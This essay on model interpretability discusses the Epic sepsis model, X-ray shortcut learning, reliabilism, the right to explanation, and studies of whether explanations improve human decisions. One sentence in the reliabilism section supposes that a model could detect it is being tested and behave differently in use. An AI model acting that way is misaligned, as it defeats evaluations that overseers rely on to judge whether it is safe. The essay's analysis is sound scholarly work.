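Epic replied that its model helped clinicians intervene early, and that hospital administrators could see the full formula. The formula was a penalised logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability and is trained with a penalty that keeps the weights small. This is far easier to follow than an X-ray network. The model was already fairly simple and failed because of its labels, so making it simpler would not have helped.

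In other tests of this version, published AUCs ranged from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals in which the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) looked at 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments. The model caught 14.7% of the sepsis cases, with a median warning time of zero minutes.

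Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes it as a large set of decision trees, trained on each hospital's own patients with a clinical definition of sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated it in live use at four US health systems, covering 227,091 patient encounters. The old version ran silently in the background, so both scored the same patients. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the health systems, and the old one's from 0.65 to 0.84. The version that is harder to follow predicted better, but Epic changed the labels, the type of model and the local training at once, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

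A prospective study like this tests the model on the data available at the time, including any gaps. The new version gives no dependable score in the first hour unless a blood count has come back, so Wong, Currey and colleagues had to exclude 9.8% to 30.1% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. They also found that the same score meant different things at different sites. To catch 60% of the remaining cases, the University of Michigan would have to send alerts at a score of 14 out of 100, and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta at 37. With thresholds set this way, only 13% to 26% of the patients who triggered an alert had sepsis.

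The study couldn't rule out that the alerts affected the labels. It counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians ordered cultures and antibiotics, so an alert that prompted those orders could make the patient more likely to be counted. Sepsis rates stayed close to their historical levels, which suggests that this effect was small. The study also didn't examine whether the new model saved lives. By Epic's count, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the old version in August 2025.

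### When good predictions mislead

A model can predict recorded outcomes well and still mislead people who use it to make decisions. The expected loss depends on what happens to people after someone acts on the model's output. A test score measures how well the output matches records of past cases, when people were acting without the model or using it differently.

Sometimes the record measures the wrong thing, as billing codes did for sepsis, or reflects treatment. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a tube into the chest. Many X-rays labeled "collapsed lung" therefore show a tube, and a network could score well just by detecting tubes. It might also do well at other hospitals, because doctors everywhere use them. But in an emergency department it could miss the patients who most need a diagnosis, because they don't have a tube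 yet. Pneumonia patients with asthma looked safe in old records for a similar reason, and a lender's records don't show whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

Using a model can also change the outcomes it predicts, which Grote and colleagues call performativity. Suppose an epidemiologist's model predicts that infections will surge if a lockdown ends, so the government extends the lockdown. If infections then don't surge, that isn't evidence that the prediction was wrong.

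### Trials and monitoring

A randomised trial is the most direct way to find out whether a model improves decisions. A hospital might give the model's alerts to the doctors of half its patients, chosen at random, and compare deaths in the two groups. Randomisation makes the groups alike on average in age, illness and everything else, so a difference in deaths larger than chance would produce is evidence that the alerts had an effect. The result also depends on whether doctors read the alerts and what they do next, so the trial tests the model as it is used.

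Trials often need many patients. If 4% of patients die without alerts, and alerts would prevent one death in 20, a trial with 10,000 patients in each group should have about 400 deaths without alerts and 380 with them. But the difference between the groups varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 27 deaths, so the trial would probably fail to detect the benefit.

*The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023) discusses an argument by the philosopher Alex John London that medical models should meet the same standard as drugs. Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing how they work, because trials have shown that the drugs are effective. On London's view, a hospital can likewise use a black-box model if a trial has shown that it benefits patients.

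Grote objects that trial results carry over less well for models than for drugs. A model may do worse in another hospital in the same city if the cameras or the patients differ. In Thailand, poor lighting at a hospital left many eye photographs unusable for a model that had outperformed specialists during development. London could reply that this calls for more trials rather than for understanding the model, but one trial still supports a narrower claim about a model than about a drug.

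Monitoring can show whether a model keeps working after a hospital has adopted it. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a network that detects COVID-19 in X-rays. Its AUC was 0.76 on one set of patients and 0.67 on another set from the same institution, collected over a period that ended eleven months later. Tracking the AUC could reveal such a fall, but only once enough true outcomes were known. A lender might wait years to learn who defaults. Monitoring also detects failures only after the model has made them, and once doctors act on a model's alerts, it becomes hard to tell a false alarm from a correct one that led them to prevent a death.

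### Computational reliabilism

Computational reliabilism is the view that a good track record and sound methods can justify trusting a model without any insight into how it works. It comes from process reliabilism, the theory of knowledge that holds that a belief is justified if it results from a process that usually produces true beliefs. *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2019) applies the idea to computer simulations. In its example, Peter doesn't need a theory of arithmetic to be justified in believing that 2 + 2 = 4, because counting small numbers is usually reliable.

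In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) argues that a person is justified in believing a machine learning model's output if and only if it comes from a reliable algorithm, meaning one whose outputs are true most of the time. People can judge reliability from what Durán calls reliability indicators. Some concern technical performance, such as error rates and tests on unusual data. Others concern whether the model fits with established science and expert knowledge, and whether other researchers have debated and replicated its results. He compares this to a microscope, which people trust because its makers used the laws of optics, its users know what they are looking at, and other scientists can check what those users report.

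So on this view, high accuracy is not enough to make a predictor reliable. Durán discusses a 2016 network by Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang that sorted more than 1,850 identity photographs into "criminal" and "non-criminal" with an AUC of 0.954. He considers it unreliable because who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and the network is not based on accepted knowledge of either.

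The main objection to relying on a track record is that it covers only conditions like those in which the model has already been used. *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence* (Duede, 2022) develops this objection for deep networks. Training can produce many networks that do equally well on the test data but behave differently in use. For example, one X-ray network might rely on the lungs and another on the metal token, yet both could get the same score in a test at a single pair of hospitals. In many fields, extreme cases are also more common than a bell curve would suggest, so even a large test set misses many kinds of extreme case. To discard the bad networks, researchers would need to know what each one relies on, and they usually can't tell. Duede accepts that scientists can be justified in trusting deep networks, but argues that past success alone can't justify that trust.

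Scorzato argues that a model must be interpretable before anyone can judge its reliability. Statistical methods can account for random errors with a known distribution, but they can't reveal errors caused by a false assumption in the model. The more complex the assumptions, the harder they are to assess.

Durán replies that reliability is a propensity to give true outputs over an appropriate range of cases, including ones that haven't come up yet. Past results are only one sign of it, and the methods and expertise behind the model are others. He also allows that a model may be reliable only locally. His example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system for recommending cancer treatments, which often disagreed with local doctors when hospitals in South Korea and Denmark tried it. A reliabilist could add that understanding doesn't guarantee success in new conditions either. As Scorzato himself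 notes, Newton's laws passed tests for more than two centuries before physicists found that they don't always hold.

This answers the charge that reliabilists have only past scores as evidence, but it doesn't establish how much evidence a hospital needs before using a model somewhere new. Grote argues that the conditions in an earlier medical version of the theory are too vague because they don't specify which checks a model must pass or how accurate it must be. Grote and colleagues add that the theory depends on experts and established standards, while in fields such as criminal justice people still disagree about how far to rely on models.

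The X-ray case gives each side some support. As a reliabilist would hope, the test in Indiana exposed the problem without anyone having to follow the network's roughly seven million parameters. But someone who already knew that the network used the hospital as a clue could have predicted the problem without any images from Indiana. People can do without such knowledge if they can test a model under the conditions in which they will use it. They need it more when such tests are impossible, as with very rare emergencies, or when the model can detect that it is being tested and may behave differently in use.

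## Whether understanding is worth having for its own sake

Suppose a bank buys a loan predictor that nobody understands or ever will, but that comes with a guarantee no real predictor could have. Across all the cases it will ever be given, and within any group of applicants, it will be right at least as often as any other way of deciding, including ways that let applicants appeal. It still makes mistakes, but if it misjudges 300 of 10,000 applicants, any other procedure would misjudge at least 300 too.

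No real model comes with such a guarantee, and much of the case for understanding models rests on that fact. People want to look inside an X-ray network because it may be using the hospital an image came from as a clue. But if the bank had the guarantee, understanding its model couldn't make the predictions more accurate. If the bank would still be missing something by not understanding the model, then understanding has some value apart from accuracy.

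The guarantee only makes sense where a prediction can be correct or incorrect. Robbins (2025), in *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, separates outputs that people can check from "ideals" such as "good candidate". A biopsy shows whether a mole was cancerous, and a lender eventually learns whether a borrower repaid. But hiring committees disagree about what makes a candidate good, and even if the person they hire does well, someone they rejected might have done better. So a perfect predictor of merit, unlike one of repayment, is inconceivable at least until people agree on what merit is.

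### The case that nothing is missing

In many cases, Krishnan argues, people want interpretability only as a means to something else, and then treat one possible solution as if it were the problem. Applied to the bank's predictor, the argument would go like this:

1. People have reason to want to understand a model only because understanding serves other ends.
2. Other means can serve those ends just as well.
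3. If something is only a means, and another means does the same job, nobody loses anything by going without it.
4. So the bank is missing nothing.

This claim is stronger than Krishnan's, which covers many cases but not all. Someone would need the stronger claim to conclude that nothing is missing. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, describes the purposes Krishnan considers and her substitutes for each.

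One goal is justification. She gives the reliabilist answer that the bank's staff are justified in believing the predictor because nobody could improve on its reliability.

Another is preventing discrimination, which auditors can look for by comparing outcomes between groups. *The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh 2022) describes a rule of thumb that US regulators use for hiring, which treats a group's selection rate as a warning sign if it is four-fifths or less of the highest group's. If the bank approves 80% of men and 60% of women, the women's rate is three-quarters of the men's, so a similar rule for loans would flag the bank without anyone looking inside the model.

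Krishnan also suggests that people need to know only which features a model used in order to combine its output with their own judgement. For example, a doctor who sees that a patient is confused, and knows that the model has no data on confusion, has a reason to depart from its estimate.

Grote similarly argues that opacity matters in medicine to the extent that it might keep a model from working on new patients or worsen the decisions doctors make with it.

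The substitute for justification works well in the bank's case. The one for detecting discrimination works only partly, because a gap between men and women doesn't show whether the bank has a good reason for it. Vredenburgh points out that under US hiring law, an employer with a troubling pattern must then justify its practice, so the statistics alone don't settle the question.

The claim that understanding is valuable only as a means to other goals is harder to establish. Reviewing the goals people usually mention can't rule out others, or show that understanding has no value of its own.

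### Objecting and planning

Vredenburgh begins with Josef K., the hero of Kafka's novel *The Trial*. The police arrest him without telling him the charge, and the authorities execute him a year later. Because nobody tells him the rules or the charge, he can't obey the rules or contest the charge. Her real-world example is a model that Washington, D.C. introduced in 2009 to identify weak teachers. Teachers who lost their jobs could find no one to explain why, and Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher, asked how officials could justify judging people by a measure they couldn't explain.

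In Vredenburgh's terms, these people lacked informed self-advocacy. They had no say in the rules, couldn't plan around them, and couldn't hold anyone to account for mistakes or unfairness. Her argument for a right to explanation has four steps:

1. People have a right to something if it is necessary to protect a weighty and widespread interest against a standing threat, at a tolerable cost.
2. Self-advocacy is such an interest in institutions that people can't avoid and that have power over them.
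3. Opaque rules and models threaten it, and explanations protect it better than other kinds of information do.
4. Institutions can provide explanations at a tolerable cost.

Krishnan's argument mainly challenges the third step, since evidence of wrongdoing might be enough without an explanation. Vredenburgh tests this step on the case of Kyle Behm, who applied for a series of low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them. A friend told him that he had scored "red" on a personality test. Behm had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, used the score to file a discrimination complaint. The evidence was enough in his case, without an explanation from any employer. But most applicants don't have a parent with legal training, and Vredenburgh argues that unless employers say why they think a score is relevant to the job, people without such help can't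 tell whether they have grounds to object.

Understanding a prediction still has some value when the bank guarantees that no other procedure would make fewer mistakes. A refused applicant can still complain that the decision was unfair. Suppose the predictor relies on whether her neighbours repay their debts. She may accept that this predicts default and still deny that it is a good reason to refuse her. Buijsman observes that people can agree on the facts and dispute the reasoning, but only if they know what the reasoning was.

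She also still has an interest in planning. Suppose she has debts of $9,000 and wants to know what to change before she applies again. The bank could run copies of her file through the predictor with lower and lower debts until one passed, say at $6,000. On Räz's account, even this counts as a small piece of understanding, because she and the bank can now say how changing her debts would change the output. The real disagreement between Krishnan and Vredenburgh is over how much people need to understand, and what they need to understand.

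Vredenburgh would let institutions use complex models and explain the decisions with simpler, approximate rules, provided that people also had free help from experts. She gives the example of an Australian algorithm that looked for welfare fraud by spreading each person's yearly income evenly over the year. If someone earned $2,000 a fortnight for six months and nothing for the next six, the algorithm would assume they had earned $1,000 a fortnight all year. If they had claimed benefits while out of work, they would appear to have been earning at the time. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could challenge their debt notices without details of how the algorithm had handled their own case.

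That worked because the description was accurate. If a simplified rule misdescribes a complex model, an applicant might spend a year paying off the wrong debt. Vredenburgh accepts that false explanations are useless or harmful. She would rule out procedures too opaque for people to learn how to comply with them when the stakes are high and a decision harms people or denies them something they are entitled to.

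Other philosophers think a general right to explanation goes too far. Cordasco and Véliz argue that explanations can serve self-advocacy only if they are true and open to independent checking, and that this requirement conflicts with accuracy when decision-makers have to discover the criteria as they go. An orchestra that had to state in advance exactly what makes a good cellist might choose worse than one that simply listened. Cordasco and Véliz conclude that when people are owed a full explanation, the reason is legality, fairness or trust. According to a 2025 summary by the research group MINT Research, Karlan and Kugelberg argue in *No right to an explanation* that such a right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. Cheon (2025), in *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*, prefers a duty to make algorithms explicable, but one that other duties can outweigh. In medical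 diagnosis, for example, accuracy might take priority.

These objections are mostly about the drawbacks of explanations or whether they are feasible. They leave open whether the bank's applicants would be better off with a free explanation that didn't reduce accuracy. Buijsman thinks they would. He draws on several philosophers who care about people's control over their own lives for the view that "even if the outcomes were exactly the same", it matters whether people could steer them. He argues that publishing a system's goals, error rates and biases would give people some control, because they could then object to the system as a whole, but it wouldn't help someone who objects to one decision.

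Yet Buijsman wants people to be able to explain the decision, not necessarily to understand the model. A loan officer might use an opaque model for support and still give reasons of her own that don't refer to it. If those reasons were good and really were hers, the applicant would have enough information to object and to plan, even though the model remained opaque.

### Arguments for final value

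We can test whether understanding is worth having for its own sake by imagining that we have achieved everything else we want from it in other ways. Suppose the bank tells refused applicants what to change, holds public hearings on its lending rules, passes every audit, and employs officers who give sound reasons of their own. Is the bank still missing something if nobody understands the predictor?

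In *Is explainable artificial intelligence intrinsically valuable?*, Colaner (2022) argues that explainable AI is valuable for its own sake. This is final value, though Colaner calls it "intrinsic". Colaner's central claim is that unexplainable systems can be dehumanising, and the paper gives three versions of the argument, based on participation, knowledge and actualisation.

The claim about dehumanisation could mean that opaque systems cause a further harm, such as a feeling of powerlessness. Explanations would then be one way to prevent that harm, and a bank might find another way. The claim could also mean that giving people reasons is part of treating them as human beings, as listening is part of a conversation. Only this second reading makes explanations valuable for their own sake. Even then, they are valuable as part of how institutions treat people, which wouldn't give anyone a reason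 to understand a model that forecasts ozone.

In *Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?*, Brand and Nannini (2023) follow the philosopher Christine Korsgaard in arguing that a moral duty must bind people whichever side of it they are on. A business owner who demands that a bank judge her application on its merits must accept that the bank's clerk could demand the same if they swapped places. Both must also be able to share the reasons behind the demand. A machine can't swap places with an applicant, so the duty stays with the clerk. But a clerk who endorses a model's recommendation without knowing what supports it can give no reason except that the AI recommended it, and Brand and Nannini conclude that the clerk is then acting as an instrument of the machine.

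That conclusion seems too strong for the guaranteed predictor. The clerk can say that the bank lends only to people who are likely to repay, and that according to the best possible forecast this applicant isn't. This combines a principle with a relevant fact, and people act on forecasts in the same way when they carry an umbrella. But the clerk can't discuss the forecast. If the applicant says that his late payments date from a stay in hospital, the clerk doesn't know whether that makes a difference. So the clerk still acts for a reason, but can't reason about the case with the applicant. Brand and Nannini themselves call the moral value of explanations instrumental, because explanations help people maintain this kind of relationship.

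Some epistemologists make a more general case for understanding, which doesn't depend on anyone being refused a loan. Linda Zagzebski points out that a good cup of espresso tastes no better for having come from a reliable machine. Likewise, a true prediction seems no better for having come from a reliable predictor, so if there is something better than merely being right, reliability alone doesn't supply it. Duncan Pritchard argues that understanding does, because it is an achievement, a success that people owe to their own abilities, and achievements are valuable for their own sake. An archer achieves something by hitting the target through skill, but not by hitting it thanks to a gust of wind. The bank's staff have many true predictions, but these aren't achievements in this sense because they don't result from the staff's own abilities.

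One objection is that many achievements, such as memorising a phone book, seem worthless. Pritchard's notion of achievement does exclude very easy successes, since it requires either a significant obstacle or significant ability. By that standard, understanding the toy scorecard would hardly count as an achievement, because anyone can follow it in a minute, while working out how a deep network functions would be a great one. If understanding were valuable mainly as an achievement, banks would have no reason to prefer models that are easy to understand.

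### Which things are worth understanding

Even if understanding is worth having for its own sake, that may not be true for every subject. Suppose the bank retired the toy scorecard in 1998 and everyone it scored has died. Someone who learns today that a late payment took 40 points off a score, rather than 45, can't use the fact and seems to have gained almost nothing. Most people can't use an explanation of why planets move in ellipses either, but many would still be glad to have it.

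The examples differ in subject matter, which may explain why the perfect predictor leaves people uneasy. A society that could forecast every default without knowing why people stop paying would be ignorant of something important about itself. But it would be missing an understanding of debt, which the predictor's formula might or might not help to provide. Economists and debt counsellors could provide it without the formula.

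Robbins gives examples in which a model's workings teach people about something beyond the model. If a network classifies moles accurately by using a feature that doctors had never connected with skin cancer, researchers can test that feature. The explanation doesn't have to match the network exactly, since the tests will show whether the feature matters. Chess players would likewise learn from knowing why a program recommends a surprising move. In both cases, people want to understand the model as a means of understanding cancer or chess, and it is this second understanding that might be worth having for its own sake.

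A model could also be interesting in itself, and some researchers study large networks out of curiosity. A loan formula is much less likely to be interesting in this way.

The intuition that something must be missing without understanding may also be unreliable. In ordinary life, understanding nearly always proves useful eventually, so people who try to imagine a case where it has no use may not quite succeed, and may be responding to benefits that the example was supposed to exclude.

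It is therefore plausible that understanding the causes of debt or disease is worth having for its own sake, but the case for understanding a lender's formula is weak. A bank with two equally accurate models still has good reasons to pick the one people can follow, but they are mostly the reasons that Vredenburgh and Buijsman give. It would be hard to justify wrongly refusing even a few more applicants just so that somebody understood the formula.

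### Asking more of machines than of people

We don't understand other people's decisions in the way that critics want to understand models. Zerilli and co-authors have asked whether this is a double standard. Zerilli counts both human beings and deep networks as systems too complex for anyone to follow step by step. If a judge passes a lenient sentence, people accept the explanation that she believed the offender was remorseful and that she wanted to rehabilitate him. Zerilli argues that explaining a model in roughly these terms is often enough for people to assess whether a decision is justified, if the explanation matches how the model behaves. London makes the same complaint in comparing medical models with drugs.

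Judges and loan officers are opaque too, so anyone who thinks that an opaque decision-maker always lacks something valuable for its own sake must think the same of them. That view is consistent, but few people seem troubled that they can't follow what goes on in a judge's brain, which suggests that they want good reasons from a decision-maker.

Even so, there are grounds for treating models differently from people. Buijsman replies that although people explain themselves imperfectly, others can assess the reasons they give. He thinks people probably wouldn't do the hard work of giving and following reasons if it didn't improve their decisions.

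People are also expected to apply their reasons consistently. A loan officer who says she refused an applicant because of two late payments will have to explain herself if she approves the next applicant with the same record. The toy scorecard treats both applicants alike, but a black box may treat them quite differently, because a post hoc explanation of its first decision does not constrain its next one.

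A model's faults may also affect every applicant to the bank, rather than only those one prejudiced officer sees. Buijsman describes Seth Lazar's argument that AI systems create and intensify power over people, and that such power needs democratic legitimacy even when its results are good.

Vredenburgh largely avoids the charge of a double standard, because her argument applies to any opaque institution, including one that uses no algorithm, like the court in Kafka's *The Trial*. She thinks the requirements for algorithms should be at least as strict as those for people, partly because explaining an algorithm can take fewer resources.

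These replies make a reasonable case for demanding more explanation from a bank that uses a model than from a single officer. But they all rely on what explanations do, such as exposing bad reasons or limiting power, so they don't support the claim that understanding a model is worth having for its own sake.

### Justification instead of explanation

If people mainly want good reasons, perhaps they should ask for those directly, as Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) propose in *Justifiability and AI*. Their proposal distinguishes a motivating reason, which moves someone to act, from a normative reason, which counts in favour of the act. If a manager promotes a friend out of friendship and the friend is also the best candidate, the friendship explains the promotion but the friend's record justifies it.

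Babic and colleagues argue that a real explanation should supply motivating reasons, and that methods such as LIME and SHAP can't supply these for a black box because they only approximate it after the fact. A justification needs only normative reasons, which people can give without knowing how the model works. On the account they find promising, a model is justifiable if there is an acceptable ethical justification for how its use distributes expected benefits and harms. They compare this to an appeal court, which checks the trial judge's decision for legal errors and sound reasons but doesn't try to discover the judge's true motives.

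They give two medical examples. If a model predicts when a patient will die, one important question is whether to tell the patient, and explaining how the model arrived at the date wouldn't answer it. If a model allocates donor organs, the most important question is whether the resulting distribution is morally acceptable.

Babic and colleagues also deny that trust requires understanding. Like London, they point to drugs, and add that people trust paracetamol because they trust the institutions that test and approve it. They argue that understanding doesn't guarantee trust either. They imagine a simple, transparent and otherwise fair algorithm for allocating organs that reduces a patient's chances by a tenth if they drive a red sports car. Anyone who understood this algorithm would trust it less.

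The example is an equally good argument for transparency. Suppose 2,000 patients are waiting, 20 of them drive red sports cars, and each patient normally has a 30% chance of getting an organ. Those 20 drivers would get six organs on average if treated fairly, but they get 5.4 under the algorithm. No audit of outcomes could detect that difference. Even an auditor who suspected the rule would need records of about 1,800 such drivers to have a good chance of confirming it. Someone who could read the algorithm would see the problem at once. So even if justifiability is what matters in the end, understanding a model may be the best way to find out whether it is justifiable.

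A justification of the overall pattern may also fail to satisfy the person who loses out. A bank could have an excellent justification for its lending policy and never share it with applicants. Vredenburgh's explanations also include normative reasons, but institutions must give them to the individual, along with the rule, so that the individual can dispute them.

### What people say they want

Philosophers' intuitions about the perfect predictor may be unusual. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies of what other people think, with 2,475 participants in the United States and Britain. In the first, 170 Americans read about uses of AI and rated how important it was that the AI be explainable "even if it performs accurately". On a scale from 1 to 5, the median rating was 4 overall,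 5 for reviewing parole, 3 for reporting political news and 2 for organising pictures. Ratings did not differ significantly between AI that made the decision and AI that only advised a person.

The result held in representative samples from both countries, with averages of 3.70 and 3.68. In another study, which varied the stakes and the supply of a resource such as a vaccine, participants cared more about explanations when the stakes were high and the resource was scarce. In a further study, participants considered models with accuracies from 60% to 90%. They rated explainability as slightly less important for the more accurate models, but the average rating never fell below 3.72.

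Nussberger and colleagues then had participants choose on a slider between a completely accurate but unexplainable AI and a completely explainable but inaccurate one. Negative scores meant a preference for accuracy. The average was −0.36 among 112 participants and −0.32 in a representative sample of 1,344. The preference was stronger when stakes were high and resources scarce, the same conditions that had made people rate explanations as more important. But it was modest, since the published test statistics imply a standard deviation of about 1.4, which puts the average only about a quarter of a standard deviation from neutral.

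Nussberger and colleagues infer from the ratings that people value interpretability "in its own right". The ratings show that people want more than accuracy, but not that they want interpretability for its own sake. A participant told to assume that an AI was accurate could still want an explanation in order to contest a parole decision or check it for prejudice. The first study also asked participants how important four motives for explanation were: to justify, to verify, to improve and to discover. Discovery comes closest to understanding for its own sake, but people also make discoveries in order to use them.

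The slider results also don't count against the idea that understanding has final value. People often give up things they value for their own sake, as when someone moves away from close friends to take a job.

van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, report on a slower method. In February 2019, two citizens' juries met for five days each, one in Manchester and one in Coventry. Each had 18 members, chosen to resemble the population of England. They heard from expert witnesses, discussed four scenarios, and voted on which of three systems an organisation should use. The votes of all 36 jurors were:

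| Scenario | Full explanation, less accurate than human experts | Partial explanation, as accurate as experts | No explanation, more accurate than experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 (86%) |
| Matching kidneys for transplant | 1 | 2 | 33 (92%) |
| Shortlisting for jobs | 7 | 20 | 9 (25%) |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 (22%) |

The jurors' reasons mostly concerned what an explanation would do for people. One group said of the kidney case, "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won". But job applicants could use feedback to do better next time, and offenders could learn what to work on in rehabilitation. Jurors also thought explanations would help people find and correct bias, and they worried more about bias outside medicine. They put little weight on accuracy in recruitment because they doubted there was a single best person for the job, which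 is close to Robbins's point about ideals.

Jurors were also asked how important it was for a person to receive an explanation, with no trade-off in the question. Of the 36, 10 called it very or fairly important for stroke and 13 for kidneys, compared with 24 for recruitment and 26 for criminal justice. A stroke is surely at least as worth understanding as a job shortlist, so the difference makes more sense if jurors were thinking about what people could do with the explanation. The votes also make it unlikely that jurors valued understanding equally in all four scenarios but gave it up in medicine because lives were at stake, as a defender of final value might say.

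The two juries had only 36 members between them, and the scenarios weren't presented in quite the same way. The medical witnesses included a patient waiting for a kidney, while the witnesses on recruitment and criminal justice were people who might use such systems. On recruitment, 14 of the 18 jurors in Coventry chose the partly explained system, but the votes in Manchester split evenly among all three systems. Attitudes may also have changed since the juries and surveys took place between 2019 and 2021, when few people had much experience of using AI.

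A survey testing whether people value understanding for its own sake would have to describe a case like the bank's predictor. It would tell participants that appeals, advice, audits and fair treatment were already in place and would work equally well without an explanation, and then ask what they would give up to have one anyway. If they would give up something, that would be evidence that they value understanding itself.

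## Whether explanations make decisions more accurate

If people want to understand a model only so that they make fewer mistakes, experiments can show whether understanding it helps. It might help developers find and fix a fault before anyone relies on the model. For example, they might notice that a pneumonia model predicts lower risk for patients with asthma. It might also help users recognize and overrule an individual output that is wrong. These two benefits need separate evidence, because a developer can spend weeks on one model and check each suspicion against data, while a loan officer may have ten minutes for each application.

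### What an explanation could add for a user

An explanation makes a user's decisions more accurate only if it helps them tell when the model is right and when it is wrong. Suppose a model is right on 80 of 100 loan applications. A loan officer follows it on 70 of those 80 and overrules it on 10 of the 20 it gets wrong, so she makes 80 correct decisions. If explanations lead her to trust the model more, so that she follows it on 75 of the 80 but overrules only 5 of its 20 mistakes, she still makes 80 correct decisions.

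Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, prove that an explanation is worth nothing to a perfectly rational user. Let X be the facts of the case, Ŷ the model's prediction and Z the explanation, and let R be the best average result anyone could achieve with the information in brackets. Then

R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ)

The explanation method calculates the explanation, Z, from the facts of the case, X, and the model's prediction, Ŷ, so Z contains only information that is already in X and Ŷ. Guo and colleagues' ideal user knows how facts, predictions and outcomes are related and has already drawn every useful conclusion from X and Ŷ, so Z can't help them. Real users haven't, so an explanation can help them by pointing to something they missed, and how much it can help depends on how much they missed.

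### Apartment prices with the formula in view

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 online participants in total predicted the prices of New York apartments. In the first, 1,000 people had help from a model and about 250 had none. The researchers randomly assigned those with a model to see its formula or only its predictions, and to use a version with two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. The versions made the same predictions for nearly all the apartments, so differences in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

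People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. But on ten ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than other people followed those of the eight-feature black box, even though copying the formula's predictions would have made their own more accurate on average.

The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its prediction was much too high. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. The researchers had invented this apartment, so it had no true price, but they also used a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms. For the real apartment, people who saw a formula made worse estimates than people who saw a black box, and people with no model did better than people with one.

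A second experiment, with prices closer to the American average, gave much the same results. In the third, participants estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and seeing the formula no longer made them worse at correcting its mistakes. This suggested that the numbers had been distracting people from the odd layout. The fourth experiment tested this by showing half the participants a warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Once again, people who saw the formula corrected the model less when they got no warning, but there was no significant difference among those who were warned.

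This is good evidence that extra detail can distract people, at least laypeople using a linear model. Experts might cope better. But the participants saw the model's actual computation, so unfaithfulness can't explain why seeing it didn't help them.

### People and AI as a team

Several earlier studies had found that explanations made people more accurate, but the AI in those studies was much better at the task than the people were. In one study, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time on their own and 74.6% with the AI's help, but the AI was right 87.0% of the time by itself, so using only its answers would have been the most accurate choice.

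In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good, so that each could correct the other. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. Some participants saw only the AI's answer and its confidence (the probability it gave that answer). Others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, this might be the words LIME ranked as most important, or a phrase one of the researchers had picked out.

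On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI alone 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%. Those who also saw LIME's highlights reached 88%, not a significant difference. Adding explanations to the AI's answer and confidence didn't significantly improve accuracy in any of the three tasks, even when a person had prepared the explanations.

These averages combine two opposite effects. Explaining the AI's answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right, but less accurate when it was wrong about beer reviews or logic questions. On book reviews, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could see its mistakes and had learned to rely on it less. Bansal and colleagues also tried showing people an argument for the other answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with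 the AI less often on those questions, but their overall accuracy didn't improve.

Participants still liked explanations. On the beer reviews, 70% of those who saw the researcher's explanations in this format said the AI's help was useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence. A bank that surveyed its officers might conclude that explanations were improving decisions when they had no effect on accuracy.

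### Clinicians and a deliberately biased model

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read about patients with respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. About half the clinicians also saw heatmaps of the parts of the chest X-ray that the model had relied on.

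Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The predictions changed this by the following numbers of percentage points:

| | Predictions only | Predictions and heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, heatmaps raised clinicians' accuracy by about 2.3 percentage points (95% interval −2.7 to 7.2). A useful benefit is therefore possible, but even a gain of 7.2 points would have left clinicians about four points less accurate than with no AI.

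The heatmaps did contain clues to the bias. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that the heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. To use these clues, a clinician would have had to realise that the model was estimating age from bone density and then using age as a shortcut for diagnosing pneumonia. Rudin's objection to saliency maps applies here because a heatmap shows neither step.

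### Newer trials and meta-analyses

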